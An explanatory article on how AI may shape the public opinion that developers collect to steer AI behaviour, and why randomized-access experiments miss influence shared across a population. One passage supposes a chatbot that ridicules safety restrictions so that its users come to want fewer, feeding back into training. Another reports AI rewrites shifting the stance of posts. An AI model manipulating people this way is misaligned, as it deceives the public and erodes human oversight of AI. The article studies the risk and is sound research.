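# Population-wide AI influence that randomized public-input experiments cannot detect

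## What a randomized test of public input compares

AI developers and public bodies now run public-input processes, which are surveys, forums or assemblies that ask members of the public how AI systems should behave. Some developers and public bodies turn the answers into rules for AI systems or tests of them. Participants often already live among AI users, read text that AI helped to write and hear from experts who work with AI, so their answers may partly reflect the technology they are judging. Researchers can look for this influence with a randomized experiment that gives only some participants access to an AI system. Comparing the two groups shows how a little more exposure to AI changes people's answers. It does not measure any influence AI has already had on both groups, and how serious that omission is remains disputed.

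### How developers and public bodies ask

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants looked at prompts on which people might reasonably want different things, ranked four AI-written replies to each and explained their rankings. They did not read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same replies by the Model Spec's standards, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and language models used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes and set others aside.

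The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a series of online deliberations called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that six rounds in 2025 drew more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, with AI helping to facilitate and translate. When asked whether an AI system that works out a better outcome should set aside the existing rules or authorities, 28% of participants said yes. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, describes the answers as "ground truth" for evaluating models, meaning that the project checks a model's behavior against them.

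Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower method, Deliberative Polling. A sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. In November 2025 the lab used this method to ask 503 people from the United States and India what they wanted from AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but grew more open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than guessing from location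 or language.

Public bodies do similar work. Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, held a national online discussion to produce a citizens' rulebook for training AI models and for governing AI in public services.

AI often helps run these exercises, too. It wrote the replies that OpenAI's participants ranked, helped facilitate the Global Dialogues, and assisted on the platform where Stanford's groups met. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned users of Claude, Anthropic's own product.

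### Why the answers should be independent

Public input is meant to let people outside AI companies steer how AI behaves. OpenAI presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behavior is shaped. Public opinion can only serve this purpose if it comes at least partly from somewhere other than the system it is supposed to steer. For example, a popular chatbot might make safety restrictions sound silly whenever the subject comes up, so that its users gradually come to want fewer of them. If the developer then surveyed the public and trained its next model accordingly, it would appear to be responding to the public but would partly be responding to its own chatbot's influence.

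It is unknown whether anything like this has happened in the exercises above, but their design would allow it. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its system as a "continuous feedback loop" that runs from public input to shared norms and evaluations, then to model behavior, and back to public input. The project sees this as a strength because it lets models keep up with what people want. The same loop could also carry a model's influence on its users back to the developer, who would mistake it for the public's instruction.

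OpenAI's 80% agreement is hard to interpret for this reason. The Model Spec may capture what people wanted anyway, or some participants may have learned from chatbots what a good answer looks like. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model was itself trained on human preference data, which further complicates the result. The survey alone cannot separate these explanations. In the Global Dialogues, 47% of participants said that interacting with chatbots makes them feel more certain about their beliefs. This figure is self-reported and isn't specific to beliefs about AI, but it suggests that many people notice some effect on themselves.

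Independence can also refer to the organizers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That would guard against a sponsor who picks the questions or experts to suit itself, but even an independent assembly could consist of people whose views AI had helped to form.

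### The experiment, step by step

A randomized-access experiment tests for this influence directly. Researchers recruit participants, and a computer randomly assigns each person to a treatment arm or a control arm. Only people in the treatment arm get access to an AI system, perhaps through a twenty-minute conversation about the policy question or a chatbot they can consult during a forum. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers calculate the difference between the two arms' average answers.

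Suppose participants answer the Global Dialogues question about overriding rules by rating their agreement from 0 to 10. If the treatment arm averages 4.6 and the control arm 4.1, the researchers estimate that access to the AI system raised agreement by half a point.

Statisticians use the idea of potential outcomes to explain what this subtraction measures. Suppose a participant, Ana, would answer 6 after using the AI system and 5 without it. Those are her two potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the effect of access on her. Nobody can observe both, because Ana either gets access or does not. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect across participants, but not the effect on Ana. Because chance alone decides who is in which arm, neither arm systematically contains more enthusiasts, programmers or people who distrust large companies. The control arm's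 average therefore estimates what the treatment arm's average would have been without access, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

Random assignment balances the groups on average, even on traits that nobody measured. This is a major advantage over comparing people who use AI with people who avoid it, because those two groups probably differed in age, work and outlook before they formed any opinion about AI.

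However, randomization does not make the participants resemble the wider public or the control arm free of AI. Ana's answer "without AI" is her answer without the access that the researchers provide that day. She may have asked a chatbot about the same issue earlier that day. The estimand, the quantity the study sets out to measure, is the effect of the added access on people who, like Ana, may already use AI.

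The phrase "the answer Ana would give without access" also relies on the assumption that her answer depends only on her own assignment, not on who else gets AI. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. It is one part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA); the other part is that "access" means the same thing for everyone who gets it. The no-interference assumption fails if Ana changes her mind because a neighbor used the AI system and then talked to her about it. In a forum people are supposed to talk to each other, so researchers usually assign whole discussion groups to one arm or the other. In an online survey of strangers who never meet, the assumption is close to true among the participants.

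It is much less plausible for a whole society. The blog essay *Randomized Experiments Can't Always Detect Equilibrium Effects* gives antibiotics as an example. A trial shows that they work very well while few people take them, but it does not predict the resistant bacteria that spread once everyone does. The essay argues that the trial measures the effect of having a treatment when most other people lack it. AI, by contrast, spread before the experiments began, so they measure the effect of getting more of it when many other people already have it.

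### What cancels out

In a hypothetical town, for example, most drivers use a navigation app. The app sends many of them down side streets, which leaves the main road emptier for everyone. A researcher finds 100 drivers who don't have the app, gives it to 50 of them at random, and times their commutes. Those with the app take 31 minutes, and those without it take 33.

The two minutes are the marginal effect, which is the change caused by giving one more person the treatment while everyone else's exposure stays the same. Suppose that if nobody in town had ever used such an app, all the cars would be on the main road and the commute would take 40 minutes. The total effect is the difference between that commute and the current one, which is nine minutes for a driver with the app and seven for a driver without it. The emptier road saves drivers in both of the researcher's groups seven minutes,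 so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels out that saving.

The total effect can even be in the opposite direction from the measured one. If the side streets had become congested instead, the two groups might take 43 and 45 minutes. The researcher would still find a saving of two minutes, although the app had made every journey longer.

The total effect of AI on public opinion is the difference between the world as it is and a world in which nobody had been exposed to AI. Some AI influence reaches both arms of an experiment alike, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. This common exposure might come from a news article that a journalist wrote with a chatbot's help, or from a phrase about AI that half the country has picked up. A randomized-access experiment can measure the marginal effect of access very well and still give no information about the size of the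 common exposure. How large it is remains a hard empirical question.

### The nearest published experiments

A brief search of work published up to December 2026 found no experiment that randomized access to AI within a full public-input process on how AI systems should behave. The evidence comes from studies with closely related designs.

The nearest example is Student Compass, which researchers at the University of Turku in Finland held in April 2026. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that 470 students met online in 86 small groups for about two hours each to advise the university on its rules for AI. They read background material, questioned experts and wrote 258 recommendations, which went to the university's leadership. A language model assisted with the discussions, though AI agents supported only some of the groups, according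 to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*. Findings on the model's effect are to follow.

Student Compass appears to be the randomized experiment described in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The abstract does not name Student Compass, but the researchers, date and topic all match. The experiment separately varies whether participants use AI to learn about the issue and whether they use it to bring different viewpoints together. This gives four kinds of group, including one that uses AI for neither. The abstract contains no results yet.

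Student Compass was a real consultation with a real recipient, which few experiments can match. But most of its recommendations concern what students and teachers should do with AI, not how an AI system should behave. The groups without AI agents had also been influenced by AI before they took part. One participant told the University of Turku that AI "has already fundamentally changed the way we learn and process information". If that is right, the change affected all the groups, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

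*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) is less closely related. It reports two trials in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. Some groups had a bot that introduced arguments nobody had raised, and others had no bot. This design does withhold the AI system under test from the control arm, but a ten-minute chat is very different from a consultation that a developer would act on.

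*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. Its 746 participants helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by arguing with AI agents themselves, by having an agent interview them and argue on their behalf, and by giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Their policy views shifted in all three processes, and shifted more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. Since every process involved AI, the study compares ways of using AI and has no AI-free arm. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) also lacks an AI-free arm, because its control group talked to a chatbot about travel.

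Public consultations have used control groups before. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll, with control groups, on proposals from a Colorado law about automated decisions. The missing experiment, which would randomize access to AI, therefore looks feasible, and the disagreement is mostly about what it would prove. Defenders hold that it remains the best test because no other method separates the influence of AI so cleanly from other differences between people. Critics reply that it misses the larger part of the influence, because comparing the two groups can't detect effects that reach both. Some methodologists are more hopeful and think that studies that vary the amount of AI across whole communities can measure much of what is missing. Others reject the AI-free baseline altogether. They argue that people have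 always formed their opinions with the tools and media around them, so a world without AI is the wrong standard for judging whether an opinion is someone's own.

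## The case for randomized access as the test

Public opinion about AI would have changed in the past few years even if no chatbot had influenced anyone. People have seen AI arrive in their workplaces, read about its failures and heard politicians argue over it. If a developer's surveys found the public more willing in 2026 than in 2024 to let AI agents spend a user's money, several explanations would fit. Chatbots may have made agents sound safer than they are, agents may have become more reliable, or people may have copied friends who already used them. A longer series of surveys wouldn't show how much each of these contributed. Those who consider randomized access the best test of AI influence start from this problem.

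Comparing users of AI with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other traits they measured, but not for unmeasured ones such as temperament.

Collecting more data doesn't fix a comparison of users with non-users, either. Suppose answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 3 points. An experiment with 500 people in each arm then has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, and one with 5,000 in each arm has a margin of about 0.1. A comparison of users with non-users in groups of the same size has the same margin, plus an error from who chose to use AI, which doesn't shrink as more people answer.

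Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, offer both kinds of evidence from the same conversations. Their chatbots tried to change people's minds about the US minimum wage and about college tuition for immigrants without legal status. A language model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Participants changed their views less when the chatbot rebutted them a lot. Rebuttal may backfire, or the chatbot may rebut stubborn participants more, in which case their stubbornness would explain both the rebuttals and the smaller change. Chen and colleagues therefore call these findings associations and make no causal claims about the strategies.

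The researchers could conclude more about the chatbots' instructions, because they randomly told some chatbots to rely on facts and evidence and others simply to persuade. In their second study, the instruction to use facts cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 percentage points to 11, while Anthropic's Claude was slightly more effective with it. Stubborn participants can't explain GPT-5's drop, because they were equally likely to get either version.

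### The DeliberationBench experiment

DeliberationBench is the experiment closest to a test of public input. Just over half of its 65 proposals concern how chatbots should behave, such as whether developers should make them as humanlike as possible, or whether they may draw on a user's past conversations without saying so. The others concern taxes, benefits, voting and energy. Hewitt and colleagues took all of them from four Deliberative Polls that Stanford's lab held between 2019 and 2023, so they already knew how people's views on each proposal had changed after they discussed it with others.

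The participants were 4,088 US adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first gave their views on the policy proposals within one of 12 topics. A computer then assigned them one of six models released in 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. It also gave them a 75% chance of discussing their topic with the model and a 25% chance of discussing travel with it. Afterwards everyone answered the policy questions again.

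The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. In the discussion arm, the models' only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and the researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a partner for exploring their own views. Those conversations averaged about ten minutes and 6.6 participant messages. In the travel arm, the researchers told the model to stay off other subjects, because participants had just answered policy questions and might otherwise have brought them up.

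Travel is a useful control topic because half of the other topics were about chatbots, and ten pleasant minutes with a chatbot might make people warm to chatbots in general, whatever they discussed. People in the travel arm had much the same experience, so subtracting their answers leaves the effect of discussing the topic. But the subtraction also removes some of AI's overall influence. If a friendly chat about Portugal makes someone more relaxed about humanlike chatbots, this design leaves that effect out. Adding a third arm with no chatbot would have captured it.

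#### Movement within one arm and differences between arms

The most quotable results come from the discussion arm alone. About 44% of its participants said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views on US policy, and about the same share said so for chatbot behavior. On the 0 to 10 scale, participants' answers moved an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 on chatbot behavior.

Those last two figures would be above zero even if the chatbots had no influence. People rarely put themselves at the same point on a scale twice, and some reconsider their views just because a survey has raised the subject. The figures also ignore direction. If one participant moves from 5 to 6 and another from 5 to 4, each counts as a one-point change, although the group's average stays the same. The larger figure for chatbot proposals is especially hard to interpret. Chatbots may be more influential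 when they are the subject, or people may have less settled views about chatbot design than about taxes and so answer less consistently.

The travel arm controls for most of this, because its members also answered twice and were just as inconsistent. If their answers on US policy had moved by, say, 0.80 points, the discussion would account for only 0.14 of the 0.94 points. Hewitt and colleagues chart the actual comparison, which shows that the discussion arm shifted significantly more than the travel arm. They describe the shifts as modest compared with those in studies that instruct a model to persuade.

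They mainly asked whether chatbots move people in the same direction as deliberation does. For each proposal, they compared the average change in their experiment with that in the original poll. The two tended to go together, and a link that strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the US policy questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. In the travel arm they found no evidence of a link (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same researchers conclude that the resemblance came from discussing the topic, not merely from using a chatbot.

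That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The travel arm had only a third as many people, so a real link would have been harder to find. Finding a link in one arm but not the other also does not show that the arms differ. Whether resembling a Deliberative Poll makes an influence good is a separate dispute.

The two ways of measuring change give different results for polarization. After the policy conversations, the standard deviation of participants' answers had grown by about 0.1, so their views had spread out slightly. This increase was statistically significant as a before-and-after change (p < 0.01) but not when compared with the travel arm (p = 0.07). A researcher without a control arm would have reported that chatbots polarize people, although the experiment provides only weak evidence that they do.

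The original polls had instead narrowed the spread by 0.13. They also brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together, whereas the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

#### Similar results from six models

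The six models moved people in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences on each topic and found a significant one only for US emissions targets, which disappeared once they corrected for running 12 tests. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the tests could have missed all but large differences. Chen and colleagues, who used much bigger groups and instructed the models to persuade, did find a stable ranking, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least.

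Participants' opinions of the models varied more than the models' effects did. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, yet the two appeared to shift views by similar amounts. Whether people liked a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it affected their opinions, which is a reason to prefer experiments over asking people how AI has affected them.

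### Experiments that set out to persuade

DeliberationBench measured the influence of models that were not trying to persuade. Other experiments give the model a side to argue, and their immediate effects are much larger. The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), assigned nearly 77,000 UK adults to conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues, or to a control group without a persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. After conversations of about nine minutes, the treatment group's agreement was on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group's. A conversation with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

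A year later, an overlapping team compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers, paid them well and let them prepare. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, much like the travel arm in DeliberationBench. The AI systems moved people by 13.9 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9, though most of the AI's effect had faded months later. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. They had randomized this restriction too, so they could attribute much of the advantage to how much the AI wrote and how fast.

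Chen and colleagues instead measured the share of people who expressed any support for a policy. In two studies with 19,145 participants in total, they compared chatbots with a placebo, usually a video on a nonpolitical topic. On college tuition for immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, and a real advocate's video raised it by 14. The video lasted at most a minute and the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the two treatments differed in amount of exposure as well as format. In the second study, where each chatbot argued against the participant's own view, the effects ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

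People who use a chatbot at home are more likely to ask it questions than to have it argue for a policy. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this kind of use in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*. They asked 1,500 US respondents four policy questions each and randomized whether a chat box appeared beside each question. They picked models whose answers on the topic had leaned strongly one way in earlier tests, but didn't tell respondents which way. Two-thirds of respondents' messages asked for information, and fewer than 4% asked for the model's opinion. Even so, respondents were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model leaned toward when they had the chat box.

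However, respondents with a chat box had to spend at least three minutes on the question, while those without one typically answered in 16 seconds. Some of the 5 points could therefore come from the extra thinking time, if people who think longer tend to arrive at the positions the models expressed. A control group that spent three minutes reading a neutral page would have shown whether this happened. The flaw is fixable, and defenders of randomization could reasonably add that it is easy to spot because the researchers had to specify exactly what each group received.

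These experiments also help the defenders by showing that randomized comparisons can detect AI influence. They have done so repeatedly, in several countries and with different kinds of control group. So if a well-run experiment within a public-input process found almost no effect of access, the reason would probably not be that the method was too insensitive, at least for conversations of similar length and intensity.

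### Why persuading a whole population is hard

Effects of 10 or 20 points seem to conflict with the view that AI has had little influence on the public. Defenders of that view reply that researchers paid the people in these experiments for their attention. Outside experiments, political persuasion has usually achieved very little. Aldahoul and colleagues summarize research showing that most attempts have minimal effects, which fade quickly and occur mainly among people who know little about politics. They cite estimates that a presidential campaign advertisement changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

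Nyhan, Pan and colleagues extend this record to AI in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, posted in May 2026. They argue that fears about AI and persuasion are likely to exceed reality. They expect most people to keep following little political news however much AI they use, and durable change in public opinion at scale to remain difficult. AI should therefore mostly reinforce existing habits. They expect it to matter in other ways, mainly by making content production and monitoring cheaper for actors with few resources, and by letting governments that control AI development build their preferred narratives into it.

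Suppose one adult in 20 had a conversation like those in the 2025 experiments, with an average effect of 9.4 points. By a rough calculation, the average opinion in the country would move by less than half a point, even before any of the effect faded. Reach matters as much as persuasiveness here, and it is harder to obtain. Both teams that ran the large UK experiments doubt that many people would have such long conversations without payment. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026), a US survey report from January 2026, describes traditional media as still the leading source and AI as only emerging.

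Beliefs about well-known politicians also seem harder to shift than views on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the leading candidates in an election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes. That is more than a typical video advertisement achieves, but well below the policy effects above. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might differ in a real campaign because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

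The argument is persuasive for elections, where people have had years to make up their minds and rival campaigns cancel each other out. It applies less well to the question of how AI systems should behave. Views on whether a chatbot should act as a companion are newer and probably less firmly held, and people can form them by using chatbots without reading any political news. The influences on those views may also cancel out less. If the leading models move people in similar directions, as DeliberationBench tentatively suggests, someone who switches models gets more of the same influence.

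The calculation also includes only people who had a conversation, on the assumption that these conversations affected nobody else. A defender of randomized access doesn't have to accept that assumption. Mass persuasion has a weak record, which is a reason to expect the unmeasured influence to be small. But that evidence comes from outside the experiment, so someone could reject it and still accept everything the experiment found.

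### One more conversation, for these people, now

The DeliberationBench result supports a firm but quite narrow causal claim. Among about 4,000 paid US volunteers, discussing a set of proposals with a 2025 chatbot for about ten minutes, instead of discussing travel with it, changed the answers they gave immediately afterwards. Survey trends and comparisons of users with non-users could not establish even this claim.

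The claim holds for the people who took part. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes for Indian participants differed significantly from those for American or British participants. A developer that consults people in 19 countries therefore can't assume that an effect measured in one country applies in the rest. Paid volunteers may also differ from people who would never sign up to argue with a chatbot.

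The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a set of one-sided information cards instead of a chatbot. On health questions, a model with a side to promote but no instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed. If the control group had been given nothing to read, the same model might have looked influential. The effect of AI is always relative to some alternative, and a public-input experiment would have to choose one that matches what its participants would otherwise have done.

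The date matters because models change quickly, and an estimate for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. Chen and colleagues ran their first study in August 2025 and felt they had to run another in November because three of the four companies whose models they had tested had newer ones by then.

Finally, the result measures only the effect of one more conversation. Many participants had talked to chatbots before, and Hewitt and colleagues asked about this at the start. Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that their chatbots' effect depended on people's familiarity with the technology, so one more conversation may work about equally well on newcomers and regular users. But prior use was not randomly assigned, so the experiment cannot show how these participants would have answered if they had never talked to a chatbot.

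## The case that shared influence cancels out

Critics of randomized access object that AI influences people through their surroundings as well as through direct use. They argue that both arms of an experiment share this indirect influence, so subtracting one arm's average from the other's removes it. They don't dispute that ten minutes with a chatbot can change people's answers.

### The algebra of cancellation

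Suppose participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, and write each participant's answer as

Y = a + bD + gS

Y is the participant's answer, and a is the answer they would have given in a world without AI. D is 1 if the researchers gave the participant access to an AI system and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of that access. S is the amount of AI in everyone's surroundings, such as posts that AI has edited and friends who have asked a chatbot about the policy. Each unit of S changes the answer by g, so the total effect of the surroundings is gS.

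In the treatment arm the average answer is a + b + gS. In the control arm D is 0, so the average is a + gS. Subtracting the control average from the treatment average leaves b.

Suppose a is 50 points, b is 2 and gS is 10. The treatment arm averages 62 and the control arm 60, so the researchers report an effect of 2 points, which is the correct value of b. But without AI both arms would have averaged 50, so AI has raised the control arm's average by 10 points and the treatment arm's by 12.

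The researchers can't recover the missing 10 points from the control arm's average either, because they observe only the sum of a and gS. They would see averages of 60 and 62 whether the population started at 50 and rose by 10, started at 60 and never moved, or started at 70 and fell by 10.

A larger sample doesn't help. With 5,000 people in each arm, the margin of error might be about 1.2 points. With 500,000, it would be about 0.1, and the estimate would only get closer to 2. Larger samples reduce chance differences between the arms, but gS is missing from the estimate because S is the same in both arms.

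Random assignment makes the average S the same in each arm, even though people's surroundings differ. A programmer in a big city probably has more AI around her than a retired farmer does, but programmers and farmers are spread evenly across the arms. This balancing protects the comparison from other differences between people, and it also means that the comparison leaves out the effect of their surroundings. Researchers could instead compare participants who have a lot of AI around them with participants who have little. But nobody assigned those surroundings at random, so this would be as unreliable as comparing users of AI with non-users.

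The equation also assumes that access has the same effect in all surroundings. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) uses a more general form. Once researchers have specified who can affect whom and how, it splits each outcome into a part due to the person's own treatment, a part due to other people's treatments and an interaction between the two. Adding an interaction term hDS to the equation changes the difference between the arms to b + hS. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot would move people by 5 points in an otherwise AI-free world, and today's surroundings reduce that by 3. The researchers would again report 2 points, which is correct for today but less than half the effect the same conversation would have had before AI spread.

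Karwa and colleagues simulated this problem with increasingly large samples. As the sample grew, the usual difference between arms became a more accurate estimate of the effect under the experiment's own conditions, but its error as an estimate of the effect on people with untreated surroundings leveled off at the size of the interaction.

### Which effect a trial estimates when people influence each other

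The equation treats S as a fixed background. Statisticians have also studied cases in which treating one person changes other people's outcomes. The average treatment effect is then ambiguous, because the effect of treating Ana may depend on who else has been treated.

*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) defines an effect that remains meaningful when one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. This expected average treatment effect is the change in a person's outcome when only that person's treatment changes, averaged over everyone in the experiment and then over all the ways the random draw could have turned out.

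They prove that under common designs the ordinary difference between the arms approaches this quantity as the sample grows, even if the researchers don't know who influences whom. The main condition is that interference is limited. Roughly, the average participant may share an influence with only a fraction of the others, and that fraction must shrink as the sample grows. An online survey of strangers should meet this condition easily. The result is reassuring for defenders of randomized access because a trial can measure something real even though people talk to each other. However, the usual margins of error may be wrong.

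Sävje and colleagues contrast the expected average treatment effect with the "all-or-nothing" effect, which is the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists the latter as the total treatment effect or global average treatment effect. The two effects are equal when there is no interference but can differ greatly when there is.

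An experiment can find no difference even when the treatment affects everyone, as a deliberately extreme example from Sävje and colleagues shows. In the example, each person's outcome equals the number of people treated. If researchers treat exactly 50 of 100 people, everyone's outcome is 50, so the two arms show no difference. But treating one more person would add a point to everyone's outcome, so the expected average treatment effect is 1, and treating all 100 people instead of none would add 100. The estimate misses even the smaller effect because the example violates the condition of limited interference.

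Better statistical methods cannot fix this problem without further assumptions about who influences whom. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (Basse and Airoldi, 2017) proves that if people may influence each other in arbitrary ways, there is no consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the sample grows.

Karwa and colleagues give a practical reason why the total effect is hard to estimate directly. Researchers need to observe some people whose entire circle is treated and others whose entire circle is untreated. If a coin flip decides each person's treatment, someone with 20 contacts has about a one in two million chance of being treated along with all of them. In a simulated network of 3,000 people, where the best-connected person had 222 contacts, 162 people effectively never had an untreated circle in 10,000 random draws. Designs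 that treat or spare whole circles together can avoid much of this problem.

Researchers in a public-input trial randomize which participants get access to AI that day, but they don't assign the participants' friends, colleagues and favorite writers to use AI or avoid it. Repeating the randomization changes who gets access, but it never produces a participant whose surroundings are free of AI.

#### Direct and indirect effects

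Some experiments can measure influence between people. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, define the average direct effect as the effect of people's own treatment on their own outcomes. The average indirect effect is the combined effect of one person's treatment on everyone else's outcomes, averaged over the people treated. In one of their examples, researchers invited farmers to training sessions about insurance. A farmer's chance of buying insurance depends on whether the farmer attended, with weight β₂, and on the share of the farmer's friends who attended, with weight β₃. The direct effect is then β₂ and the indirect effect is β₃.

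This is almost the same equation as Y = a + bD + gS, with β₂ in place of b and β₃ in place of g. But researchers decided which farmers attended, so some farmers had many trained friends and others had few. That variation lets them estimate β₃. A survey that gives a chatbot to a few thousand strangers has no comparable variation in the participants' surroundings, so researchers can estimate only b from it.

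Hu and colleagues also prove that when researchers assign treatment by independent coin flips, the direct and indirect effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everybody's chance of treatment. Predicting what wider adoption of AI would do therefore requires both effects. Let S be the share of a person's contacts who use AI. Suppose S is now one half and g is 20, so gS is 10 points as before. If a popular new release adds 10 users for every 100 people, the average answer rises by 0.2 points because the new users have access, and by another 2 points because everyone has more users among their contacts. A forecast based on the trial alone would include only the 0.2 points.

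### When AI edits what people say to each other

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way the surroundings could come to matter more than direct use. Online platforms have begun to offer AI that rewrites or explains users' posts, and LinkedIn had such a feature for more than two years before withdrawing it. If the AI leans slightly in one direction, everyone on the platform reads slightly slanted versions of what other people think.

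The researchers first tested whether AI shifts text toward particular positions. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, and asked them to draft posts from the arguments and to improve the existing posts while preserving their voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the original and rewritten texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The rewrites changed in stance despite the instruction to preserve meaning. When Google's Gemma improved existing posts on six topics, it shifted them toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. Models from different families had largely similar biases. People did not rate the texts, so the results depend on how well the classifiers recognize a stance.

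#### The model

The researchers then built this drift into a standard mathematical model of how people influence each other, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1 and revises it in rounds:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

The first term pulls person i back toward their initial opinion, and its weight λᵢ is their stubbornness. The second term is a weighted average of what they hear from others, where Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i. The function f is the AI's edit. Without AI, f leaves opinions unchanged, so person i hears what person j really thinks.

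In the simplest version the edit is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that remains after the edit, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged. The edit pulls every other opinion toward ν.

Editing everyone's starting opinions once would shift their average by (1 − m)(ν − x̄), where x̄ is the average starting opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They also derive how far the average moves in the long run, compared with a world without the edits:

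long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

This formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Friends who influence each other equally would meet the second requirement. The long-run shift is larger than the one-off bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which means that people are open enough to others, and the edits preserve enough of each opinion, for people to pass changes on.

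#### A worked illustration

In an example with invented values, stubbornness is 0.3, m is 0.8, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and the average starting opinion is 0.4. The one-off bias is (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.06, so in the first round people hear an average opinion of 0.46 instead of the true 0.4.

People move part of the way toward what they hear, to an average of 0.442. In the next round the AI edits these already shifted opinions, and the average rises to 0.466 and then to 0.479. Stubbornness holds people back a little more each time, and the average settles at about 0.495. The long-run shift is therefore about 0.095, or 1.6 times the one-off bias.

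Suppose researchers run a trial in this population after opinions have settled. They randomly choose a few people and shield them from the AI's edits, so that they read exactly what their contacts think. Everyone else keeps reading edited posts. A shielded person's opinion becomes, on average, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.495, or about 0.467, while the others remain at 0.495. The researchers report an effect of about 0.029, although the total effect is 0.095.

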